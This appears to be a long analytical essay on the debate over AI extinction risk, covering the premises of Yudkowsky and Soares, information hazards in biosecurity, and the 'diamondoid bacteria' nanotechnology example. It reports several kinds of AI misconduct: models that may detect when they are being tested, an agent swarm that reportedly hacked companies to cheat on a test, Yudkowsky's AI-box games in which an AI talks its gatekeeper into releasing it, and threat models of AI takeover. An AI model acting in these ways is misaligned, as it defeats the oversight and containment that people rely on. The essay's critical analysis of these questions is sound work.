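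The second and third premises cause more difficulty, because the essay also says that evidence counts against the theory. It says that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the theory would "most naturally predict" such plotting. If that observation hurts the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Perhaps the essay means that Yudkowsky and Soares won't let anything count against the theory, but that is a criticism of how they argue, not of the theory itself.

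S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who replied to the essay, says that the theory doesn't predict plots today. No current model could survive without people or take over, they say, so it would gain nothing by trying. This defends the theory but makes it harder to test, since good behaviour by weak systems is then little evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison is fair if there is no evidence for the suspicion. Someone who suspected a coworker would want to know how they behaved when they thought nobody was watching, and researchers can try to find out the same about a model.

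Both sides also argue over whether the known failures are alien or human. Barnett and colleagues say that people also blackmail, cheat on coding tasks, flatter and express antisemitism. S.K. replies that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed an unexplained obsession with spirals. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made what seems a better point, that the word "alien" hardly matters. A single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. If so, showing that an AI has human-like drives is not very reassuring, given what people have done with power over others.

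On the fourth premise, Barnett and colleagues are right that training has more direct access to a network than evolution has to a brain, but access isn't the same as control. Another commenter noted that the formula engineers use to score a model, and the rule for updating it, are simple enough to fit in DNA. Nobody chooses the individual parameters. Barnett and colleagues also say that a person brought up to think that charging interest is immoral will predictably come to think so. S.K. offers extramarital sex as a counterexample. Many cultures taught people to condemn it, but this did not stop them from doing it.

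Researchers knew that systems exploit badly chosen rewards before Yudkowsky wrote about AI safety, which gives sceptics a good reply to admirers who sometimes credit him with predicting the faults of today's models. One sceptic cited *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a 1998 paper on a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for heading towards a target but forgot to penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles. The example supports one premise of Yudkowsky's argument, but he can't claim it as a successful prediction.

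### Testing the claim through its premises

A lot therefore depends on the fifth premise, that people will get to fix problems gradually. OpenAI made its models more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing faults and correcting them. Barnett and colleagues point to Microsoft, which is powerful enough to resist outside control in some ways but far from able to take over the world. AI systems would pass through the same intermediate stage. But engineers can correct only the faults they notice, and S.K. argues that leading models can probably detect when someone is testing them.

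Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes the best known of the incidents of summer 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking companies. Dario Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as one of his reasons for greater worry. Such incidents show that some capable systems will pursue a goal in ways their makers didn't authorise. They don't show whether a system would try to get rid of people, or whether it could beat people who were determined to stop it. Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, says that "ordinary security engineering" would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

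Other premises can also be checked. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, holds that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that at each new generation of GPT models since 2019, Pinker has seemed to think it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. This is an opponent's summary of Pinker's record, but it shows that the premise about growing ability has been testable for years and has held up. Pinker's point about experiments, which Kraus also raised, still stands.

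Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, writing in Noema magazine in 2023, proposed tests that would come later on the path to extinction. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, partly because AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep people around. That would change only if someone had fully automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction. They call such steps "checkpoints" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

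Soares worries about the same threshold. He told CNN that robots able to build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots would amount to "a new mechanical life form", and that people might pass the point of no return without noticing. The two sides therefore agree on a sign that anyone can watch for, but disagree about whether people would react in time. Robots are a long way from that point. As the CNN reporter noted, Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling the Optimus robot. This test would not satisfy someone who expects an AI to invent a quicker method, as Soares does.

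In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask how humanity might survive AI instead of how AI would kill everyone. They reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or governments could ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. A sceptic can say which of these stories they believe, and researchers can look for evidence on each without anybody describing a weapon. But the argument still depends on AI having the physical means. "Extremely powerful" has to include the ability to kill everyone, or the second premise would be false, and Xing and Khlaaf doubt that AI will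 have that ability.

### Ten routes at 5% each

People who won't commit to one route to catastrophe sometimes say there are too many to list. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin above 90% within the lifetime of people now alive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several things would be enough to cause ruin. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues similarly about ability, saying that speed or mathematical skill alone could let AI quickly outperform people.

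Suppose there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one happens. A critic who refutes one route lowers that chance only to 37%.

The total depends on whether the ten routes are independent. They would not be independent if they all needed the same step, such as an AI getting and keeping control of physical resources while people try to stop it, because all ten would fail if that step failed. How far this lowers the total depends on whether the 5% is each route's chance once the shared step has succeeded, or its overall chance with the difficulty of that step already counted.

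| Chance that the shared step succeeds | Total, if 5% is each route's chance once the step has succeeded | Total, if 5% is each route's overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | 8% | 19% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% | 5% |

On either reading, the total chance can't exceed the chance of the shared step, no matter how many routes there are.

Soares lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive, rather than ways for an AI to kill people. Someone has to find a safe way to use AGI, researchers have to solve alignment in time, and the organisations involved have to recognise a real solution and keep the technology from leaking. He concedes that these are correlated, because a civilisation that is competent at one is more likely to be competent at the others. So however many conditions he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance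 that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of Covid.

Soares's own list also assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity. The blogger titotal, who played Stockfish without its queen, pointed this out in a comment under the post. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is "crap" by the standards of what is possible. He gave the example of Go, where only about a year passed between the first AI victory over a professional and the last human victory over the best AI. His reply returns the argument to skill at board games and the question of how much the stronger side's starting resources matter.

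Someone who claims that there are ten independent routes to catastrophe but refuses to describe them still has to know them well enough to say that they don't all depend on the same thing. RAND's findings on nuclear war and engineered disease suggest that they often do, since people currently control the means in both cases. The number of routes is also easy to inflate, because a speaker can split one into three by describing it in more detail. Ng's method has the opposite weakness, since a critic can always lower the estimate by adding another step and multiplying by another small probability.

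### Hand-washing, drifting continents and the ozone layer

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether people should believe that one thing causes another before they know how. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), proposed that to establish a cause, doctors normally need evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present and evidence that some mechanism connects the two. Critics reply that doctors have often done without evidence of a mechanism, using aspirin for decades and general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they worked. The critics add that a convincing mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede death. When researchers ran a trial, more patients died on the drugs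 than on a placebo.

Ignaz Semmelweis had an explanation for why hand-washing saved lives, although in the popular story his colleagues rejected the practice because he had none. In 1847 he had the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. He thought doctors had been carrying decaying matter from the dissecting room on their hands. Historians point out that he didn't publish a full account until 1861, that he insulted his critics, and that he insisted on a single cause for nearly all childbed fever, which his critics had reasons to doubt. His case seems relevant to whether warnings about AI need a stated mechanism, though neither Barnett and colleagues' essay nor Soares's post makes the comparison.

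Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He had matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, but the forces he suggested were far too weak, as the physicist Harold Jeffreys showed. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), argues that the missing mechanism doesn't explain why American geologists rejected the idea. By the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested that slow currents beneath the crust could carry the continents, and most American geologists still weren't persuaded. Oreskes puts more weight on their views about how to do geology, which Wegener seemed to violate by arguing for a conclusion he had already reached. Most geologists accepted that continents move in the 1960s because of new evidence from the sea floor, while they were still debating what drives the movement.

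These cases suggest that people can reasonably believe a claim without a full mechanism, but only when there is something to observe. Semmelweis could count deaths before and after the hand-washing. Wegener couldn't measure the continents' movement, but he could examine the traces it had left. Nobody has seen a superintelligence drive a species extinct. In Russo and Williamson's terms, the AI case has almost none of the first kind of evidence, so it must rely mostly on the second.

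The ozone layer is a closer parallel in that respect. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans, would destroy it. They had laboratory chemistry and a stated mechanism but hadn't measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The warning was right that the gases would destroy ozone, though the original paper hadn't predicted where the hole would open or the reactions that caused it. But Molina and Rowland had shown one way the damage could happen and roughly how large it could be, and other chemists could check each reaction. That is much less than a full account of how the world ends, but it is more than Soares gives when he says that an AI could start from almost nothing.

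## Why do some refuse to describe a route on safety grounds, and how is the refusal received?

Someone who thinks they know how AI could kill eight billion people may call the mechanism an information hazard, because a reader might want to try it, or some part of it. Molina and Rowland could publish their chemistry safely because nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from true information, so anyone who refuses on this ground implies that the route, or some part of it, would work. Several of Bostrom's categories apply to extinction scenarios. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can help an attacker directly. A general idea can help without any data, because a capable developer may be able to work out the rest. Even a fact that anyone could look up becomes more dangerous when someone draws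 attention to it. An attacker has many possible ways of doing harm to search through, and an expert who names the most promising ones greatly shortens that search.

People often respond to a refusal by saying that everything is online already, but drawing attention to it is still dangerous. Scattered facts online are also easier to use now that AI can collect them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, describes a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting everything from one question and hunting for the pieces yourself, probably without success. But if a chatbot can assemble the pieces, one speaker's silence also protects people less than it used to.

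Bostrom deliberately didn't try to work out how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. His categories show that a route could be dangerous to publish, but the speaker still has to judge whether a particular one is. He also warned that an adversary who notices clumsy secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable. This happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

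People who refuse to describe a route worry mainly about human readers. Soares expects a superintelligence to find methods that no person has thought of, so it would hardly need the help, but a terrorist group or a government weapons programme might. The danger therefore lies mostly in describing the biological or technical means of killing people, though a detailed account of how an AI system would break into something could also help a human attacker.

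### Who has refused, and why

In one online discussion of AI risk, a commenter complained that most writing on the subject is less persuasive because it skips over how AI would kill people. The commenter claimed to have "a few very specific world-ending scenarios" but had hesitated to share them for fear of making them more likely, and asked when the benefit of persuading people would outweigh that risk.

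Someone replied that anyone able to control the first superintelligent systems would already know most such scenarios, and that about 99.9999999% of the audience would have no power to carry them out. Taken literally, that leaves eight people out of eight billion who could. They have probably thought of the plan already if it needs a government or a leading AI company, but eight is far too many if one person could carry it out.

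The reply also argued that the commenter was surely not the first to think of these scenarios. That is probably true, but timing still matters. If a weapon design would become public in ten years anyway, publishing it today gives attackers ten more years with it and takes away ten years in which defenders might have prepared.

The best-known refusal in the field had little to do with safety. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous AI in a sealed computer, able only to exchange text with a human gatekeeper. He thought a superintelligence would persuade the gatekeeper to let it out. Two people who doubted this each played the gatekeeper in a private chat of at least two hours, with Yudkowsky as the AI. He offered one $10 and the other $20 if they kept him in, and both let him out.

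The players in the AI-box experiments agreed to reveal nothing except the result. Yudkowsky wrote on the rules page, "No, I will not tell you how I did it." When a mailing list member asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that he didn't want people to read them and say they wouldn't have been convinced. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", which is closer to a safety reason, though it reads like a joke.

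In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He also quoted strangers' reactions to the secrecy. One called him the scariest person the internet had ever introduced them to, and another wondered whether he had faked the tests.

Someone might withhold a route to extinction for the same reason, because a listener who hears one can always explain how they would have blocked it. That may be a good debating tactic, but calling it a safety precaution would be misleading. Most refusals have no second witness, but in Yudkowsky's games the gatekeepers could confirm that they had let him out. Outsiders still couldn't judge whether the game resembled a real conversation with an AI, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

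AI companies have mostly withheld details about misuse. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether AI could help someone misuse biology. He said models could already supply some hard-to-find knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably, and might do much more in two or three years. He left out the technical details. Anthropic had briefed government officials privately, and he said they found the results disquieting.

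Outsiders had to rely on published studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of those studies, found them often speculative and limited in their methods and transparency, and found no immediate risk from the models of that time. The officials may have seen better evidence, but outsiders could not know whether they had.

### Nielsen's paradox

Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute, argues in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the most direct way to make a strong case for extinction risk is to describe a detailed and convincing path to it, but that every improvement to such a description adds to the risk. Working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would be far more persuasive than the suggestion that a superintelligence might invent one, but nobody should write them. Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that doomers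 never describe in convincing detail how things will go badly. He understood the frustration, but he called the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

He also points out that a route a person can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence, which is why the worry is about human readers. This also limits what a published route could prove about AI, because a critic could reply that the route only shows how dangerous the weapon is.

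Nielsen also notes that a strong enough argument for extinction risk would probably change what people do and so help to avert extinction. Publishing a route could therefore alarm a government into acting, though it could also help an attacker. Which effect is larger depends on the route. Almost anyone could follow the recipe in his antimatter example, but some routes would need a state's resources, or an AI far beyond any that exists. Describing one of those would give an ordinary reader very little to act on, so the paradox seems to cover fewer scenarios than he suggests.

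Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks they are wrong to do so because the more basic problem is the power such systems would give to whoever uses them. If he is right, the route most likely to persuade these sceptics involves human misuse, which is also the most dangerous kind to publish.

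Nielsen says his paradoxes would hold whether worries about superintelligence were well founded or "total baloney". This makes them awkward for a listener, because someone who knows of no route can use them to justify silence just as well as someone who knows of a terrible one.

### What a listener should infer from a refusal

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker has a sound route, meaning one that experts would accept as workable. Suppose also that speakers who have one refuse to describe it 60% of the time, and speakers who don't always refuse. Out of 100 speakers, 30 with a sound route and 50 without one would refuse. Since only 30 of the 80 who refuse have a sound route, a refusal should lower the listener's belief from 50% to 37.5%.

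In general, if p is the listener's starting belief, r is the chance that someone with a sound route refuses, and s is the chance that someone without one refuses, Bayes' rule gives:

belief after a refusal = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

With a starting belief of 50%, the result depends only on how r compares with s.

| Chance that someone with a sound route refuses | Chance that someone without one refuses | Belief after a refusal |
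|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 62.5% |

When everyone refuses, a refusal doesn't hurt anyone's credibility. The CIA relies on this when it will "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds certain records, an answer it has to give whether or not they exist. People who warn about AI could likewise adopt a fixed rule never to discuss routes. Refusing would then not count against them, though it wouldn't persuade anyone either. The last row is also realistic, since people without a sound route often publish an unsound one. If they do so more often than people with a sound route disclose theirs, a refusal is weak evidence that the person has a sound route.

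These figures are for whether the speaker has a sound route. The refusal should lower the listener's confidence that AI could kill everyone by less. Suppose the listener puts the chance of extinction at 20% if the speaker has a sound route and 5% if not, since the speaker could be right without one. The refusal then lowers the listener's overall estimate from 12.5% to about 10.6%.

Economists have studied the same inference in markets. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately asked what buyers should think when a seller could prove the quality of a product but says nothing. If ten sellers have goods with qualities from 1 to 10 and all stay silent, buyers who pay for the average quality they expect will pay 5.5. The sellers with 6 or more then prove their quality to get a better price. Buyers now know that a silent seller has 5 or less and pay only 3, so the sellers with 4 and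 5 speak up as well. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if disclosure is costly, for example because it helps a competitor. If proving quality costs each seller 2, sellers with a quality of 6 or more still prove it, but the other five stay silent and buyers pay them 3, so buyers can no longer assume that a silent seller is the worst one.

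Someone who refuses to describe a route because it is hazardous is claiming to face this kind of cost. But investors can usually estimate what a company would lose by revealing its plans, whereas a listener can't check how dangerous a route is without seeing it. Verrecchia's cost is also the same for every seller, so the best sellers still disclose. With routes to extinction, the harm from disclosure probably rises with quality, because a better route is more dangerous. The people with the best routes may then have the most reason to keep quiet, and a sceptic who judges the case by published scenarios may be looking at a poor sample. That is possible, but someone with no route would also find it convenient to say.

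### Thorstad and the biosecurity reply

In 2023, David Thorstad began a series of blog posts arguing that engineered diseases pose less existential risk than many effective altruists suppose. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members fund much of the work on AI risk and biosecurity. Thorstad found it hard to get anyone to explain the risk to him. Senior people in the movement, including some who worked in biosecurity, told him that the details were an information hazard. When he suggested that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment, they refused. One of them acknowledged that he couldn't believe them without a detailed argument, and said they could accept that.

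Nobody is obliged to give a philosopher with a blog the details of a weapon, but withholding them from officials whose job is to prevent attacks is much harder to defend. The best defence is probably that governments have run biological weapons programmes themselves, and that officials leak information. Even so, the people who refused were asking others to put money and careers into the problem, and Thorstad was right that they hadn't given an outsider enough reason to agree.

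Some people in the field share his concern. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), a researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secrecy leads junior people to defer to senior ones without understanding their reasons. It quotes a mentor who believed that advocates who can't explain their policy proposals make others suspicious, and that a backlash had already begun. In the comments, someone who ran a local group reported that members, including biologists and engineers, often dismissed the whole area. They had no access to the threat models, the descriptions of possible attacks that worry specialists, and this seems to have put off the people best able to judge the argument.

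Defenders of secrecy answered that most policies can be justified without the frightening details. Natural pandemics are reason enough to stockpile basic protective equipment, and the risk of a laboratory accident can justify better equipment. The post had suggested that high-end respirators were harder to justify this way, because buying them for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion and they would last only about five years. One commenter thought that accidents would justify those too, and that talk of deliberate attacks would add little. Another doubted that a scenario detailed enough to prove extinction would be worth the hazard, since few people outside the movement care much whether a disaster would kill everyone or only a great many.

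This is a good defence of the policies, but it leaves the claim about extinction without public evidence. Estimates within the movement differ widely. Another commenter noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had put the existential risk from engineered diseases at 3% over a century, while 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, put the risk from biological catastrophes at around 0.1%. An outsider cannot choose between figures that differ by a factor of thirty if the evidence behind them is private.

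A grantmaker at Effective Giving, which advises donors, admitted that information hazards were only one cause of the field's secrecy. Others included the time it takes to publish, relations with possible donors and worries about public relations. When someone withholds something as an information hazard, reasons like these may also be involved.

### Between silence and publication

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that if careful people refuse to talk, discussion may move to unregulated forums, where well-intentioned people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance. They wanted people to learn which information they can safely share. Scientists and officials have tried several ways of sharing only part of what they know.

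A private briefing can work when its recipients can check it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt set up a committee that could question other physicists. But secret evidence can also mislead the people who see it. In 2003 the US government went to war in Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and voters could not check its intelligence. A briefing about AI might convince the officials who receive it, but the public would still have to take the danger on trust.

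Publishing findings without methods has a poor record. In late 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity read two unpublished papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals, and recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details. Nobody had a working system for giving those details to scientists with a legitimate need for them, and the panel changed its mind after seeing revised versions. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

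In 2013 researchers in California withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it looked. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites the case as evidence that existing security arrangements handle hazardous information badly. It recommends judging the hazard before the research starts, and disclosing results in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

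Publishing everything has drawn at least as much criticism. In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, objected that media coverage then spelled out the implications for anyone who had missed them. The team counted proof that the synthesis was possible among the benefits of its work. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) rejects this reasoning because it would let scientists create a new pandemic risk to show that one exists, which is a laboratory version of Nielsen's paradox. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) recommends that people who find a gap in DNA-order screening take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard when they report it, and leave any biology to professional threat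 assessors working under classification rules.

Review by a trusted third party is the most useful option for a sceptical listener. An independent expert could read the route in confidence. If that expert would endorse 90% of sound routes and 10% of unsound ones, an endorsement would raise the belief of the listener who had fallen to 37.5% to about 84%. If the expert were a friend of the speaker who would endorse 90% of sound routes but 60% of unsound ones, it would rise only to about 47%. Because independence matters this much, a reviewer who already works on AI risk would probably persuade few sceptics.

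Esvelt has proposed that DNA manufacturers check for hazardous biological information without revealing it, by screening customers' orders under one-way encryption on servers that third parties can verify. A computer can't check a route to extinction this way, but a small panel of specialists could read it under classification rules and report only which steps they found plausible. No one appears to have published such a report on a route by which AI would kill everyone. Even offering to undergo this kind of review would be some evidence that a speaker has a sound route, because a speaker without one would have much more to fear from it.

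## What happens when warners give an example they do not expect to come true?

Someone who thinks a real route to human extinction is too dangerous to publish can give a stand-in example instead. The example is meant to show that there is at least one way software could cause extinction, without giving an attacker anything usable, so a listener should judge whether it could happen rather than whether it will.

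The best-known example is about nanotechnology, which here means building machines the size of bacteria or smaller. Yudkowsky has used versions of it since at least 2008.

### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gets onto the internet and has people assemble its first components without knowing what they are making. The components build tiny machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria", that multiply, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

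Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this and might think of something better. That is a stronger claim than an illustration needs to make, because it requires the scenario to be physically possible, and an illustration can be useful even if some of its details are wrong. He said he used nanotechnology because other people had already analysed in detail what it could do. Safety doesn't seem to have been his main reason for choosing it, though the example is safe to publish because nobody knows how to build the machines.

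Yudkowsky gave larger audiences shorter versions of his example. In a 2023 article for TIME, he wrote only that an AI that started out on the internet could use commercial laboratories to build artificial life or manufacture things molecule by molecule. The example drew little comment because attention went to the article's statement that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The loudest critics accused him of calling for violence, and a reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing. When Steven Levy interviewed him for WIRED in September 2025, Yudkowsky guessed that he would die suddenly. To make this more accessible, he suggested that something the size of a mosquito or a dust mite would land on the back of his neck. He didn't think it was worth working out how it would kill him, so specialists would have had no mechanism to check.

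Some people who share Yudkowsky's worry doubted the 2022 version. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, pointed out that winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose. An AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because people keep its electricity running. Yudkowsky can reply that an AI with such machines could build its own power supply, but then the scenario depends entirely on the machines. Paul Christiano replied to the list that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already be able to kill people in more boring ways.

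### What titotal found

The blogger titotal (2023), a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, tried in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* to find out what "diamondoid bacteria" meant and how close anyone was to building them. Google Scholar had no matches for the phrase. The earliest use titotal could find was a 2021 tweet, and Yudkowsky seems to have invented the term.

The example had some real research behind it. In the 1980s and 1990s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would assemble objects molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build a "nanofactory" that could make many things, including copies of itself. They chose diamond-like carbon because few other materials seemed strong enough. They planned to finish the first three of their four steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by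 2030.

The group first had to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale a tool can't grip the atoms and let go. It has to bond to them, bond them to the surface, and then pull away, and the atoms may come with it. In one of the group's simulations, the atoms came away with a germanium tip four times out of five and with a silicon tip every time. The group later reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also suggested that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

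Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond, got a few poor images of the surface, and switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether the atoms have landed in the right place. Moriarty added that IBM scientists had used a probe to spell the company's initials in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

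titotal guessed that at the current rate of research a nanofactory of this kind was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all, and that it wouldn't be made of diamond-like material. They were more impressed by work on tiny structures folded from DNA, including one that had targeted tumours in mice.

titotal's examination is limited because it covers only the next decade or so and assumes that AI will not rapidly improve itself, whereas Yudkowsky's example is about a superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a reader complained that the evidence therefore hardly touched the real disagreement. titotal asked what could count as evidence about a superintelligence's limits, if not the physical difficulty of the task, which seems a fair question. Moriarty's ten months don't prove that a superintelligence would fail, but they do show that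 some of the difficulty was in the laboratory, where better theory wouldn't have helped.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that the question was whether a million superintelligences could build advanced nanotechnology within a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamond-like material at about 5%. In reply, titotal argued that the need for experiments would slow an AI down. If it relied on people in a laboratory, it would have to work at their pace, and to replace them it would first need people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought building the laboratory might take less than a year with an obedient nation to help. He admitted that his 50% was a guess and suspected that titotal was guessing too. He defended the general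 claim but thought the specific version that Yudkowsky had made famous was unlikely.

### The argument about bonds

Yudkowsky replied in the same thread in November 2023. He kept the example but wrote that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" "causes people to panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways". (Mechanosynthesis is the technique of pushing atoms into place.)

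The new description caused another argument. Covalent bonds are the strong kind that hold a diamond together, and titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of them. Yudkowsky had often said that something like static cling holds proteins together. He defended this by saying that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. A protein engineer said they had understood him and roughly agreed. An organic chemist said that weak forces do keep some proteins in shape, but that collagen and other proteins that give the body its mechanical strength have strong bonds along their whole length.

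By this point several people with scientific training were discussing the chemistry of collagen, which has little to do with whether AI would kill anyone. An example meant as a brief illustration can easily become the subject of the debate, particularly when its author has to defend it.

The more relevant scientific objection is that self-replicating nanobots would face the same chemical limits as living things. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that they would have to build themselves from the same common elements as bacteria and use the same chemical energy, and that people beat tigers because they can forge iron, but a nanobot can't carry a forge. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a critique of the 2022 example, includes a similar objection that the chemist Richard Smalley raised against Drexler in 2003. Smalley said that making atoms react in just the desired way requires "something very much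 like an enzyme", which living things already have.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution can reach a design only through small changes that each help the organism, so it misses many designs. Freely rotating wheels, for example, have evolved only about three times. An engineer can change several things at once. Yudkowsky is probably right that better designs than bacteria exist, and titotal put the chance of that above 95%. But evolution has been running for more than three billion years, so it doesn't follow that anyone could find such a design quickly.

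### What a failed example should change

Refuting an example doesn't refute the claim it illustrates. If someone warns that a burglar could get into a house, perhaps through the cellar, and the cellar has no door, the burglar might still use a window. LessWrong readers disagreed about whether a failed example should count against the warning at all. One compared Yudkowsky to a woman who keeps saying that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. The reader thought she could still be right, but that people should trust her prediction somewhat less. Another replied that Yudkowsky was predicting sabotage, and had mentioned boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship.

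How much a failed example matters depends on how likely a good one was. Suppose a listener puts the chance that an AI could find a route to killing everyone at 50%. Suppose also that a human's best example would survive expert checking 30% of the time if the AI could find a route, and 10% of the time if it couldn't, because experts miss some flaws. One failed example should then lower the listener's belief to about 44%, and ten independent failures should lower it to 7.5%.

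Yudkowsky might say that a good example was never likely, because no human could guess a superintelligence's route. In that case a failed example would be weak evidence, but so would a successful one. If only 12% of examples would survive even when a route exists, one failure lowers the listener's belief from 50% to about 49%, and a success raises it only to about 55%, compared with 75% on the earlier figures. Someone who offers an example as support has to accept that its failure counts against them, by a rule of probability that Yudkowsky has long taught his readers.

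The failure also matters for Yudkowsky's lower bound, which required the machines, or something equally deadly, to be possible. In the case of the diamond version, titotal gave reasons to doubt that. Yudkowsky could instead make a broader claim about small, strong machines, but nobody has analyzed those in comparable detail, and he chose nanotechnology because it had been analyzed in detail.

Listeners also use an example to judge the person who gave it. titotal thought that people who looked up "diamondoid bacteria" and found nothing would assume that Yudkowsky was making things up. One reader of titotal's post had loathed the term since realising that Yudkowsky invented it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of effective altruism, called the idea "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. titotal also worried that such errors drive away people who know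 some chemistry, so that those who remain are the ones who don't check. These are a few people's reactions, but the effect is plausible, because a chemist who can't assess a claim about superintelligence can easily assess one about bacteria.

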